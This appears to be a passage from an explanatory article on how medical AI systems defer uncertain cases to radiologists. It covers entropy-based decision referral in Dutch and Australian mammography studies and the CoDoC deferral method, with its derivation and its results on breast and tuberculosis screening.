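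Their model first marks suspicious regions in the images and then estimates how likely each one is to be malignant. The researchers tried eight measures of uncertainty. The one that worked best was the entropy of the mean probability of malignancy for the most suspicious region. For a probability *p*, entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%, and falls to about 0.29 when *p* is 5% or 95%. A limit on entropy therefore works like a pair of cut-offs equally far from 50%, so the Dutch rule resembles the German one. The main difference is that the Dutch researchers applied the limit to the worst region but decided on recall using a score for the whole examination.

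Two women from the Dutch data illustrate the rule. A 63-year-old with an invasive cancer had a score of 44 out of 100, too low for the model to recall her. But the entropy was 0.98, which counted as uncertain, so her mammogram would have gone to the radiologists, both of whom had flagged it. A 52-year-old had a score of 30 and an entropy of 0.57, which counted as certain, so the model would not have recalled her. The first radiologist had also cleared her, but the second had flagged her, and arbitration led to a recall that found an in-situ cancer. Hers was the only screen-detected cancer in the test that the model would have missed with a prediction that counted as certain.

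The model was certain about 38% of examinations, and the radiologists' workload fell by the same percentage. Accuracy stayed about the same. Per 1,000 examinations, the combined strategy found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 under double reading. The German study reported a gain in accuracy, but it compared its rule with a single reader, which is easier to beat than double reading.

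Here too, the model was less accurate than the human readers. AJMC, the news site of the American Journal of Managed Care, reports a sensitivity of 69.2% for a single reader and 72.3% for double reading. At the same specificities, the model had a sensitivity of only about 62%. A standalone model could have found as many cancers as double reading, but only by recalling 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice the usual number.

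Using the model's uncertainty to decide which examinations to refer reduced the number radiologists had to read. A simpler strategy ignored uncertainty and sent the examinations with the highest scores to double reading. To keep detection and recall at their usual levels under that strategy, radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of all examinations, compared with 61.9% under the entropy-based rule.

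The model's AUC was 0.96 on the certain examinations and 0.87 on the uncertain ones, so the uncertainty measure did identify examinations where the model was less reliable, but the radiologists were less reliable on them too. Allegretto quotes Verboom in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* as saying that radiologists "also made more mistakes" on the examinations the model was unsure about. Double reading found 88.9% of the cancers among the certain examinations. Its overall sensitivity was 72.3%, and about 59% of the cancers were among the uncertain examinations, so it must have found only a little over 60% of those.

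The invented hospital had the same kind of overlap, and the Dutch figures show how it could mislead a real hospital. Suppose a better model had a sensitivity of 65% on the uncertain examinations, at the same specificity as the radiologists. Double reading finds only about 61% of the cancers in these examinations, so the model should keep them. A hospital that assumed double reading would find its usual 72% would hand them to the radiologists instead.

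In the Dutch study, deferring was still the right choice because, although double reading did worse than usual on the uncertain examinations, the model did even worse. On the certain examinations, the model's sensitivity was 85.4% and double reading's was 88.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the difference is real, the radiologists were slightly better on these examinations too, and letting the model decide them is justified by the time it saves rather than by better decisions.

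Uncertain examinations more often came from younger women with dense breasts, but their cancers did not clearly differ in type or size from those in other examinations. There was therefore no clear sign of a kind of cancer that the model doubts and radiologists recognise easily, although the test half contained fewer than 200 cancers, which may have been too few to reveal a moderate difference.

Under this strategy, the model alone would have made 19% of the recalls. Verboom and colleagues, quoted in AJMC, suggest a more cautious version in which the model decides only examinations with a low score and high certainty, and radiologists read the rest. This would remove the safety net, leaving a form of normal triage with a better test of which examinations are safe to clear. All the mammograms came from one unit and one make of machine, and Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the exact numbers probably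 would not hold in other countries.

### A model that beats single readers but not the whole system

Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria tested a stronger model. Their data covered 149,105 screening examinations of 92,839 women between 2016 and 2019, and included interval cancers as well as those found by screening. Victoria, like Denmark, uses double reading with a third reader as arbitrator. The average first or second reader had a sensitivity of 66.3% and a specificity of 95.6%, compared with 75.0% and 96.0% for the model. With a suitable threshold, the model could beat 74 of the 81 readers who had read at least 1,000 examinations.

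The full reading system was better still, with a sensitivity of 79.8% at the same specificity as the model. The third reader accounts for much of this. Third readers, who could see both earlier verdicts, caught 97.5% of the cancers among the disputed examinations. The model did worse on those examinations.

The researchers then simulated five ways of using the model. In one, it decided everything alone. In another, a single radiologist read each examination with the model's advice. The other three combined the model with the existing system:

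- The model replaced one of the first two readers, and a third reader still settled disagreements.
- The model recalled women with very high scores and cleared those with very low ones, and the usual two or three radiologists decided the rest. This is decision referral with double reading behind it.
- The model decided nothing, but the 90% of examinations with the lowest scores went to one radiologist instead of two.

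| Pathway | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Unnecessary recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 79.8 | 96.0 | – | – | – |
| Model alone | 75.0 | 96.0 | fewer | about the same | none |
| Model replaces one reader | 82.3 | 96.3 | +33 | −354 | −48% |
| Decision referral | 81.7 | 96.6 | +25 | −779 | −80.7% |
| One reader for low scores | 77.2 | 95.7 | −35 | +425 | −46% |

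*Sensitivity and specificity in per cent. The last three columns give the change from the current system over 149,105 examinations.*

Decision referral beat the current system on both measures while radiologists read only about a fifth of the examinations. Replacing one reader found eight more cancers than decision referral, but it caused 425 more unnecessary recalls and needed far more readings. The third arrangement did worse than the current system. It divides the work much as the Swedish MASAI trial did, but without that trial's decision support.

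The decision-referral result also rests on fewer assumptions than the result for replacing a reader. When the model replaces a radiologist, it creates disagreements that didn't occur in practice, so researchers have to estimate how a third reader would have settled them. The researchers drew these decisions at random, using third readers' past error rates. They warned against reusing the replaced reader's verdict, as other studies had done, because a cancer that is hard for one reader to detect is usually hard for the next. Under decision referral, the deferred examinations went through the same process as they had in real life, so the researchers could use the recorded decisions. They set the thresholds on a separate group of women, choosing the pair with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity among those that made neither measure worse than under the current system. However, they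 had trained the model on women from the same state programme, so its measured performance may be better than it would be in a test elsewhere.

For the main results, the researchers assumed that radiologists decide their cases without seeing the model's opinion, except for the third reader when the model replaces one of the first two. They also simulated automation bias, where readers see the model's opinion and sometimes change their minds to agree with it. When readers did this regardless of whether the model was right, the performance of decision referral moved closer to that of the model alone, which is worse than the current system. The same bias improved a single radiologist's performance on average, because the model was the better reader, so whether automation bias does harm depends partly on how accurate the readers are without it.

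Double reading with arbitration also made the middle band worth deferring. In all three studies, the people who received the uncertain examinations were more accurate overall than the model, whether they were single readers in Germany or full reading teams in Utrecht and Victoria. None of the studies simulated the harder case, in which uncertain examinations go to one radiologist who is less accurate than the model. Thresholds chosen on the combined result might then leave the radiologist only a narrow band of examinations, or none.

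Even in Victoria, the best division of work between the model and radiologists may differ from woman to woman. On first screening visits, when radiologists have no earlier mammograms to compare with, the model could outperform the whole reading system. On later visits, it did better than the average single reader but not the system. The simulated decision-referral rule used the same thresholds for both groups, so it could not defer to radiologists less often on first visits, when they had less to add.

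## How does CoDoC learn which cases to defer?

The researchers in Germany and Victoria tried pairs of thresholds on past cases and kept the pair that worked best. CoDoC also chooses cases by the model's score alone, but it first estimates, for every possible score, how much better or worse the results would be if clinicians decided instead of the model. Dvijotham and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, call this estimate the advantage function. CoDoC defers a case if the advantage at that case's score is above zero.

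To fit the function, a hospital needs three facts about each past case: the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's decision, and the truth from a biopsy or other follow-up. It doesn't need the images. The fitting goes as follows:

1. Freeze the diagnostic model and run it on past cases that played no part in its training.
2. Record the score, the clinician's decision and the truth for each case.
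3. Sort the cases into four groups: cancers the clinician flagged, cancers the clinician missed, healthy women the clinician cleared, and healthy women the clinician recalled. Draw a smooth curve of the scores in each group.
4. Combine the four curves into the advantage function and mark the scores where it is above zero.
5. Repeat this with different amounts of smoothing, and keep the version that does best on a separate validation set.

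The frozen model scores each new mammogram. If the score falls in a marked region, clinicians read the mammogram as usual, without the model. Otherwise, CoDoC compares the score with the operating point to call the mammogram positive or negative. Google DeepMind released the code as *Repository for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians (CoDoC)* (2023), whose disclaimer rules out any clinical use.

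### Why the model stays frozen

Dvijotham and colleagues gave up the advantage of training the model and the deferral rule together, because a hospital usually can't alter a commercial model. The obstacles they name are intellectual property, limits on data sharing, engineering work and regulation. A regulator reviews accuracy figures for the version the manufacturer tested. Retraining that version on local mammograms would produce a model with different errors, which would need testing again.

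CoDoC does not change the model's scores, so a hospital can add it to a product whose workings are secret. Leaving the model unchanged also removes one regulatory problem, but CoDoC still changes what the product is used for. The model decides every case that CoDoC does not defer, and a regulator that cleared it to advise radiologists has not necessarily cleared it to decide cases by itself.

The fitted rule also depends on the model staying the same. Suppose CoDoC has found that radiologists do better than the model on mammograms that score 0.3. If an update to the model gives those mammograms a score of 0.4, the old rule will defer the wrong cases. The hospital would have to run the new version on its past cases and refit the rule, although it could reuse the radiologists' decisions and the biopsy results.

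A model usually does better on images from its own training than on new ones. If a hospital fitted CoDoC to those training images, the model would look too reliable and CoDoC would defer too few cases. Dvijotham and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with British mammograms, because they fitted CoDoC to cases that developers had used to adjust the settings of an earlier version of the model. For a second mammography model, tested at NYU Langone Health in New York, they say the examinations used to tune CoDoC came from the model's training cases. If so, the model's scores on them may have been better than on new patients.

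### From the objective to the rule

CoDoC tries to make this sum as large as possible:

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

The programme chooses the weight λ, which ranges from 0, where only specificity counts, to 1, where only sensitivity counts.

The rule follows from looking at one score, *z*, at a time. Let *f*₁(*z*) be the density of that score among diseased cases, or how common it is in that group, and *f*₀(*z*) its density among healthy cases. Let *h*₁(*z*) be the clinician's chance of being right about a diseased case with that score, and *h*₀(*z*) the same chance for a healthy case. Let *a*(*z*) be 1 if the model calls disease at that score and 0 if it doesn't.

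The model makes the same call on every case with the same score. It therefore finds either all the diseased cases at *z* or none of them, a share of *a*(*z*), while the clinician finds a share of *h*₁(*z*). Handing these cases over changes overall sensitivity by *f*₁(*z*)[*h*₁(*z*) − *a*(*z*)]. The model is right about a share of 1 − *a*(*z*) of the healthy cases, so specificity changes by *f*₀(*z*)[*h*₀(*z*) − (1 − *a*(*z*))]. Weighting the two changes by λ and 1 − λ gives the advantage:

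*A*(*z*) = λ *f*₁(*z*)[*h*₁(*z*) − *a*(*z*)] + (1 − λ) *f*₀(*z*)[*h*₀(*z*) − (1 − *a*(*z*))]

The advantages at separate scores add up, as the losses on individual cases did, so the best rule defers all cases at scores where the advantage is positive and none where it is negative. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal in this sense for any operating point.

Below the operating point, the model calls every case healthy, so *a*(*z*) is 0 and the advantage becomes

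λ *f*₁(*z*) *h*₁(*z*) − (1 − λ) *f*₀(*z*)[1 − *h*₀(*z*)]

Here clinicians can find cancers that the model would miss, but they can also raise false alarms that it would not. Above the operating point, *a*(*z*) is 1 and the advantage is

(1 − λ) *f*₀(*z*) *h*₀(*z*) − λ *f*₁(*z*)[1 − *h*₁(*z*)]

Above the operating point, deferral lets clinicians clear healthy women whom the model would recall, but they may miss cancers that it would catch. A higher λ therefore discourages deferral above the operating point and favours it below. Dvijotham and colleagues tuned some versions of CoDoC to raise sensitivity without lowering specificity, and others to raise specificity without lowering sensitivity.

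Each of the four quantities in the formula describes only diseased cases or only healthy ones. A hospital can therefore add cancer cases to its tuning set without distorting the rule, as long as they are typical of the cancers it sees. This helps a great deal in screening, where cancers are rare.

CoDoC can also include a penalty for each reading. The advantage at a score then has to exceed the penalty multiplied by the share of all cases with that score, so the hospital does need to know the usual mixture of diseased and healthy women. Changing the penalty or λ doesn't change the four curves, so the hospital only has to redo the last part of the calculation. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) propose a different method in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. They reweight the data towards cases on which the model has a low loss, do the same for the expert, and base deferral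 on the ratio between the two results. This method also avoids retraining, because moving the cut-off is enough to change the deferral rate.

### Two bands of scores

In this invented example, both bands lie below the operating point, so the model would call every woman in them healthy. The example replaces the densities with the shares of all cancers and of all healthy women that fall in each band.

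| | Just below the operating point | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers (*f*₁) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Share of all healthy women (*f*₀) | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Radiologist's chance of finding a cancer (*h*₁) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Radiologist's chance of clearing a healthy woman (*h*₀) | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.5 | +0.0185 | −0.0195 |
| Decision | defer | model keeps |

*Invented numbers.*

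The band just below the operating point contains 10% of all cancers and 2% of all healthy women. A radiologist would find 40% of those cancers, which raises sensitivity by 4 percentage points, and would recall 15% of those healthy women, which lowers specificity by 0.3 points. With the two changes weighted equally, the net gain from deferring these cases is 0.5 × 0.040 − 0.5 × 0.003 = 0.0185.

Deferring the low scores to the radiologist would lower specificity by 4.5 points, because she recalls only 5% of healthy women in this band but nearly all healthy women are in it. Sensitivity would rise by 0.6 points, because the band contains few cancers. Weighting the two equally gives a net change of 0.5 × 0.006 − 0.5 × 0.045 = −0.0195, so the model keeps these cases.

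In a screening round of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, deferring the band just below the operating point would take about 205 readings. It would find 2.4 more cancers on average and recall about 30 more healthy women, or about 12 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Deferring the low scores would take nearly 9,000 readings and find 0.36 more cancers, with about 450 false alarms, or more than 1,200 per extra cancer.

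Setting λ at 0.5 weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which makes a missed cancer count for much more than a false alarm. This round has 9,940 healthy women and 60 with cancer, so finding one more cancer raises sensitivity about 166 times as much as one more false alarm lowers specificity. The programme will therefore accept up to 166 false alarms to find one more cancer. Deferring cases that score just below the operating point adds well under 166 false alarms for each extra cancer found, while deferring cases with low scores adds far more.

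If the programme counted every error equally, it would set λ to the share of women with cancer, here 0.006. CoDoC would then maximise plain accuracy and defer neither band. In the band just below the operating point, the model calls every woman healthy and is correct for 97% of them, whereas the radiologist is correct for only 84%. The radiologist is still worth consulting there, despite making more errors, because the programme counts a missed cancer as much worse than a false alarm.

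Both decisions stay the same for any λ between about 0.07 and 0.88. With a lower λ, CoDoC would stop deferring the band just below the operating point, and with a higher one, it would start deferring the low scores. Many bands in real data will have an advantage closer to zero, and whether CoDoC defers them will depend on the exact value of λ.

Another invented example is a band just above the operating point, where the model would recall everyone, with 10% of all cancers and 3% of all healthy women. If radiologists found 80% of these cancers and cleared 90% of these healthy women, deferring to them would lower overall sensitivity by 2 points and raise specificity by 2.7, for an advantage of +0.0035 at λ = 0.5. At any λ above about 0.57, the missed cancers would outweigh the false alarms avoided, so the band would stay with the model.

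### Why small tuning sets need smoothing

In practice, a hospital has to estimate the four curves from a limited number of cases. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that threshold search, the method behind decision referral, becomes unreliable when there are few cases, because many pairs of thresholds can fit the tuning set equally well. They call this underspecification.

Suppose that, in a small tuning set, the radiologist and the model disagreed on only three cases that scored below an operating point of 0.5. The radiologist recalled two women with cancer, who scored 0.35 and 0.42, and a healthy woman, who scored 0.12. The best rule for these cases defers the two cancers but not the healthy woman. Any lower threshold from 0.13 to 0.34 does this, so all of them have the same sensitivity and specificity on the tuning set.

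Those thresholds could perform very differently on new patients. Low scores are common among healthy women, so a threshold of 0.13 might send radiologists many more examinations than one of 0.34. If a hospital chose the threshold that needs the fewest readings, that threshold would be just below the lowest-scoring cancer the radiologist happened to find, and the model would then clear a new patient whose cancer scored 0.33.

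CoDoC avoids the tie by smoothing the scores with a standard statistical method called kernel density estimation. The method replaces each observed score with a small bell-shaped curve centred on it, then averages the curves. For *n* cases with scores *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the estimated density at *z* is

(1/*n*) × [*K*(*z* − *z*₁) + … + *K*(*z* − *z*ₙ)]

where *K* is the bell curve, with an area of 1. A cancer that scored 0.35 thus counts as some evidence about scores of 0.33 and 0.37 as well, and as weaker evidence about 0.25.

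Without smoothing, the advantage is zero between 0.12 and 0.35, because the radiologist and the model never disagreed there. With smoothing, the two cancers raise the advantage and the healthy case lowers it, so it crosses zero within that range. If all three cases carry equal weight and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.05, the crossing is at about 0.23, and CoDoC would defer from there upwards. With a realistic λ, each cancer would count more than the healthy case, which would lower the crossing point.

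The answer still depends on the amount of smoothing. If the standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the same three cases would put the crossing at about 0.15. Too little smoothing makes the function follow chance gaps between the observed scores, while too much makes it mix scores at which radiologists do well with others at which they do badly. Dvijotham and colleagues found no amount that suits every data set, so they fitted several versions of the rule and used a validation set to choose one. They then ran that version only once on the held-out test cases.

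For the British mammograms, CoDoC's developers fitted the curves to 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and used about four times as many cases to choose among the fitted rules. If first readers did about as well on these cancers as on those in the test set, they found roughly 150 and missed 90, which is enough to draw a usable curve for each group.

The New York tuning set had 7,074 examinations but only 26 cancers. Each cancer accounts for almost 4 percentage points of sensitivity, so one woman's result can change which thresholds the search selects. The radiologists in New York found 96.7% of the cancers in the test set. If they were as sensitive on the tuning set, they missed about one of the 26, and the curve for missed cancers was estimated from a single score. Smoothing spreads out that score but can't replace the information that more missed cancers would have provided.

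CoDoC did better than threshold search on new cases in New York. On the larger British set and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, the two methods gave nearly identical results. This is expected in theory, because threshold search amounts to the same calculation without smoothing, and smoothing makes less difference when there are many cases and the observed scores lie closer together. The evidence that smoothing helps in practice therefore comes mainly from one tuning set with 26 cancers.

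Dvijotham and Cemgil say that CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred cases, and *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, an earlier abstract of the work, reports success on a new population with just 40. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how many of the cases were cancers. In the tuning data from one American screening centre that was new to the model, 139 of the 8,783 cases were cancers. Forty cases drawn at random from that centre would contain fewer than one cancer on average, and 300 would contain about five. A hospital fitting the rule to so few cases would have to choose a set with enough cancers, preferably including some that its radiologists missed.

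### What the score cannot distinguish

CoDoC treats two women with the same score alike, whatever their age, breast density or history, and better estimates of the curves would not change that. In Victoria, radiologists could add more accuracy on later visits than on first ones. Suppose that, at some score, deferring the women on later visits would add 0.010 to the objective and deferring those on first visits would subtract 0.015. CoDoC uses the total, −0.005, so it lets the model decide for both groups and misses the gain of 0.010.

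The score also doesn't show why the model is unsure. A middling score may come from a faint tumour, a harmless scar or a badly positioned breast. A radiologist could recognise the badly positioned image and ask for another, but CoDoC can't defer that image without deferring every other image with the same score.

The rule also doesn't account for which radiologist is working. The estimates *h*₁ and *h*₀ are averages over the people who read the past cases, but a department may have one reader who does far better than average at a given score and another who does worse. Fitting separate curves for each reader would account for this but leave very few cancers per reader.

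Dvijotham and colleagues note that a radiologist may notice diseases on a chest X-ray that the tuberculosis software does not classify. The reference standard was a laboratory test for tuberculosis, so the researchers gave radiologists no credit for spotting other illnesses when fitting the deferral rule. CoDoC may therefore let the model decide an X-ray on which a radiologist would have found something important.

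If a new X-ray machine shifts the model's scores, the deferral rule will keep using the old curves until the hospital collects new outcomes and refits it. The hospital would have to monitor the scores over many patients to notice the shift.

The score can still carry some indirect information about the patient. In the British data, CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, although age was not one of its inputs. The model had much lower specificity than the first reader on these women, and their scores presumably fell in the deferral region more often. CoDoC recovered much of the specificity the model had lost, but it couldn't do better than the reader. A 72-year-old whose score fell outside the deferral region still got the model's decision, as a 55-year-old with the same score would have.

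## How much did CoDoC gain, and when did it gain nothing?

CoDoC treats two patients with the same score identically, but it can still beat both the model and the clinicians if it defers at the right scores. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on mammograms from England and the United States and on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. No clinician worked with the system. For each deferred case, the researchers looked up what a clinician had decided at the time. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". Most of the detail is in the 2022 preprint, but the main claims also appear in the *Nature Medicine* version, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023).

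### A weaker reader who still helped

The English test set included 25,856 women, a random tenth of those screened at two centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. The model was more sensitive and more specific than the first reader, so a screening programme that compared only average accuracy would have had no reason to consult that reader. Dvijotham and colleagues nevertheless fitted some versions of CoDoC that deferred to the first reader and others that deferred to double reading.

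| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9 | 93.9 | none |
| First reader alone | 62.7 | 92.8 | 1 |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6 | 91.8 | 0.34 |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4 | 96.5 | 0.15 |
| Double reading alone | 67.6 | 96.1 | 2.1 |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0 | 95.1 | about 0.7 |
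| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3 | 96.9 | about 0.7 |

*Sensitivity and specificity in per cent, from Dvijotham and colleagues.*

When paired with the first reader and tuned for specificity, CoDoC would have recalled about 660 fewer healthy women than the model alone and missed about two more cancers. This would have required roughly 3,900 readings, or about six for each false alarm avoided. Letting the first reader decide every case would have produced about 280 more false alarms than the model alone, so the gain came from choosing the cases on which the reader did better.

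Tuning for sensitivity would have found about 32 more cancers than the model alone, with about 530 more false alarms and 8,800 readings. Deferral may not account for all of this gain, because lowering any model's threshold can find more cancers at the expense of more false alarms. The other version is clearer evidence for deferral, because its specificity rose by 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 2.9) while its sensitivity fell by only half a point, and a change of threshold alone would be unlikely to achieve that.

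Dvijotham and colleagues call a result non-inferior if it is worse by no more than five percentage points. The sensitive version lost 2.1 points of specificity, so its specificity counts as non-inferior. Five points is a wide margin for screening, where most women are healthy. Double reading raised a false alarm in 3.9% of the healthy women, so losing five points of specificity would more than double the false alarms.

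### The claims about double reading

Double reading had higher sensitivity and specificity than the model, but using CoDoC to choose between them still improved on double reading alone. When tuned for specificity, CoDoC found about three more cancers than double reading and raised about 200 fewer false alarms, with a third as many readings. When tuned for sensitivity, it found about 14 more cancers than double reading but raised about 250 more false alarms.

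The published paper reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same false-negative rate, and 66% less work for clinicians. The workload figure is consistent with the fall from 2.1 to 0.7 readings per woman. The false-positive figure is harder to reconcile with the preprint's table, where false positives fall from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, or by about a fifth. Part of the gap may arise because the version in the table also found slightly more cancers than double reading, and a version that found only as many could produce fewer false positives. The recall rate falls by only 15%, from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, because it also includes women with cancer, who make up about 11 of those recalled under either arrangement.

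Dvijotham and colleagues also propose replacing double reading with CoDoC and a single reader. They describe this as more accurate than the historical double reading, for 15% of one reader's workload. But in their table, specificity is 0.4 points higher than under double reading and sensitivity is 3.2 points lower, so a programme would avoid about 100 false alarms and miss about 13 more cancers. A programme could reasonably accept the missed cancers in return for cutting more than nine-tenths of its readings. Deferring to double reading instead takes about 14,000 more readings across the test set and finds about 16 more cancers, or one for every 900 extra readings.

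The 66% saving is somewhat higher than others have found. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* concludes that triage by AI consistently halves radiologists' workload without compromising detection. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* estimates a saving of 40% when the company's model serves as the second reader. A radiologist still reads every mammogram in that arrangement, so the saving can't go much beyond half however accurate the model is. CoDoC saves more because nobody reads the mammograms it leaves to the model.

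### Two American test sets

The preprint uses the name "US Mammography Dataset 2" for two different sets of American mammograms. One comes from NYU Langone Health. Google DeepMind directs requests for that data to Krzysztof Geras, a researcher there. The other comes from a community screening centre and appears in the main results table as "Dataset 1". The differences in that table exactly match those reported for the test on a new population, so they are the same result.

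At NYU, the model was much weaker than a single radiologist, with 86.7% sensitivity and 70.0% specificity compared with 96.7% and 84.5%. CoDoC kept the radiologists' sensitivity and raised specificity to 90.9%, with 0.47 radiologist readings per examination. Even this model's scores could identify many healthy women. The model raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists on the half of the examinations it decided, and the radiologists decided the rest.

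The NYU result is weak evidence about missed cancers because the test set contained so few. It had 7,074 examinations but probably only about 30 cancers, since the researchers split 61 examinations with malignant lesions evenly between tuning and testing. A sensitivity of 96.7% then means 29 of 30 cancers were detected. One more missed cancer would lower sensitivity by 3.3 points, so CoDoC could be somewhat less sensitive than the radiologists without the difference being detectable in this test.

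The community centre supplied 8,981 test examinations, 174 of them with cancer, from a population the model had not been trained on. The single reader also had digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. The reader's sensitivity was 50.0% and specificity 88.0%, slightly better than the model's 48.3% and 86.3%. CoDoC reached 56.9% and 87.5% when tuned for sensitivity, or 50.0% and 91.2% when tuned for specificity. The specificity version would reduce recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000 examinations while finding as many cancers as the reader.

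The gain in sensitivity is less certain. It is about 12 more cancers than the reader found, with a confidence interval of about one to 23. The workload is also unclear, because Dvijotham and colleagues report both a 55% reduction in readings, which would leave 0.45 per case, and a figure of 0.55 readings per case. Either way, the reader still decided about half of the examinations.

This population was new to the model, but the researchers had fitted the deferral rule to 8,783 examinations from the same centre. The test therefore shows that a hospital can refit CoDoC around a model that has become less accurate, but not that a rule fitted in one hospital will work unchanged in another. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of models' stated confidence on brain scans, warns that researchers fit such rules to data resembling the data they will use them on, and that decisions based on estimated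 disease probabilities shift when the balance of diseased and healthy cases changes. CoDoC is partly protected against that shift because it uses separate curves for diseased and healthy cases, but those curves may differ between hospitals.

*Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* also reports 11% fewer false positives for lung cancer at the same sensitivity, with 93% less work for clinicians, on CT scans from a large national screening study. The abstract in *Nature Medicine* mentions only breast cancer and tuberculosis. The lung result is hard to judge without the number of cancers or the sensitivity of the model and of the clinicians.

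### Five tuberculosis products in Dhaka

Tuberculosis was CoDoC's hardest test, because all five models the researchers compared on the same patients were better than the radiologists. The data came from *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB) from chest X-rays?* (Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020), which covered 23,954 people aged 15 or over who came to three screening centres in Dhaka between 2014 and 2016. Nearly all had symptoms, most often a cough. Each person had a chest X-ray and an Xpert test, which checks sputum for the genetic material of the tuberculosis bacterium. The Xpert result served as the reference standard and was positive for 15.3% of people.

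In ordinary use, patients get the Xpert test only if their X-ray suggests tuberculosis. A false alarm wastes a test, while a miss can leave somebody with untreated tuberculosis. Using software alone to read the X-rays is a realistic option. The World Health Organization recommended such software in March 2021 as a replacement for human readers in people over 15, as Qin and colleagues note in a revision of their paper.

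One of three radiologists, with ten, six and one years of experience, read each X-ray, knowing only the person's age and gender. Counting every X-ray they graded as possibly or highly suggestive of tuberculosis, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 62.5%. All five products had higher specificity at the same sensitivity. The difference was 2.0 percentage points for InferRead DR, made by the Chinese company Infervision, and 13.4 points for CAD4TB, made by Delft Imaging Systems in the Netherlands. The developers let the researchers use the software for free but had no part in the study's design or analysis.

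Each product also needs its own deferral rule, because the same score means different things in different products. At a threshold of 0.8, JF CXR-1 found 93.0% of the people with tuberculosis, while InferRead DR found 35.4%.

Dvijotham and colleagues fitted CoDoC to half of the people and tested it on the other half. In the test half, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. The paper identifies the manufacturers only by number.

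| Manufacturer | Model alone | With CoDoC | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 / 65.6 | 90.5 / 68.3 | −0.4 | +2.7 |
| 2 | 89.5 / 62.5 | 89.3 / 64.2 | −0.2 | +1.7 |
| 3 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 | −0.5 | +5.0 |
| 4 | 91.9 / 67.9 | 90.6 / 70.8 | −1.3 | +2.9 |
| 5 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 | −1.0 | +2.6 |

*Sensitivity / specificity in per cent, and changes in percentage points, from Dvijotham and colleagues.*

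For manufacturers 1 to 3, specificity rose while sensitivity stayed almost the same. The published paper reports a 5–15% reduction in false positives. The models from manufacturers 2 and 3 were almost equally accurate, and neither was much better than the radiologists at these thresholds, yet manufacturer 2 gained 1.7 points and manufacturer 3 gained 5.0. Average accuracy can't explain that difference. The radiologists' errors must have overlapped less with those of manufacturer 3's model, or that model's scores must have better indicated where the overlap was small.

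The gains also required very different amounts of radiologists' work. Among 1,000 people like those in Dhaka, about 847 would have a negative Xpert test. With manufacturer 3's model, CoDoC would send about 263 X-rays to a radiologist and avoid 42 unnecessary tests, or one for every six readings. Avoiding one test would take about 15 readings with manufacturer 1's model and about 19 with manufacturer 2's. Where radiologists are scarcer than test cartridges, the gains with these two models may not be worth the radiologists' time.

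A centre using one of the weaker products might do better to switch software, because Manufacturer 5's model alone was more sensitive and more specific than any of the three successful combinations of a weaker model and a radiologist.

Dvijotham and colleagues found no superiority for CoDoC over the model alone with manufacturers 4 and 5. Specificity rose by about as much as it did for manufacturer 1, but sensitivity fell by a full point or more. A higher threshold would have had much the same effect. qXR, made by the Indian company Qure.ai, and CAD4TB were the two most accurate products in Qin and colleagues' comparison, so they are probably the products of manufacturers 4 and 5. When CAD4TB's sensitivity fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, its specificity rose from 70.0% to 72.9% without any radiologist, which is about the same exchange as in the table for manufacturer 4.

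In one successful case, Manufacturer 3's model gained ten points of specificity for each point of sensitivity it lost. Changing the threshold gave the two least accurate products in Qin and colleagues' study less than two points of specificity for each point of sensitivity lost.

### What the upper-bound check rules out

CoDoC might have failed with the two strongest models for reasons that a better method could fix. The tuning half might have been unrepresentative by chance, or the scores at which deferring would help might have lain in several narrow bands that CoDoC missed. Dvijotham and colleagues tested both explanations by letting the rule defer in up to ten separate regions of the score and fitting it directly to the test set, which gave it advantages that no real rule could have.

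Fitting a rule to the same patients used to test it is normally a serious mistake, because the rule exploits coincidences in their data and looks better than it is. Here the overestimate was deliberate, because if even this rule barely improves on the model, a rule fitted to other patients has little chance of doing so. For manufacturers 4 and 5, the rule fitted to the test patients performed very close to the model alone. For the other three, there was room for improvement, and CoDoC achieved some of it on patients it had not been fitted to.

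Limiting the rule to ten regions keeps it from memorising the test set. If every patient had a slightly different score and the rule could use unlimited regions, it could draw a tiny region around each patient whom the radiologist had judged correctly and the model had not, and so reach the ceiling of perfect deferral. Ten regions are enough to follow any pattern that could plausibly recur in new patients, but too few to pick out thousands of individuals.

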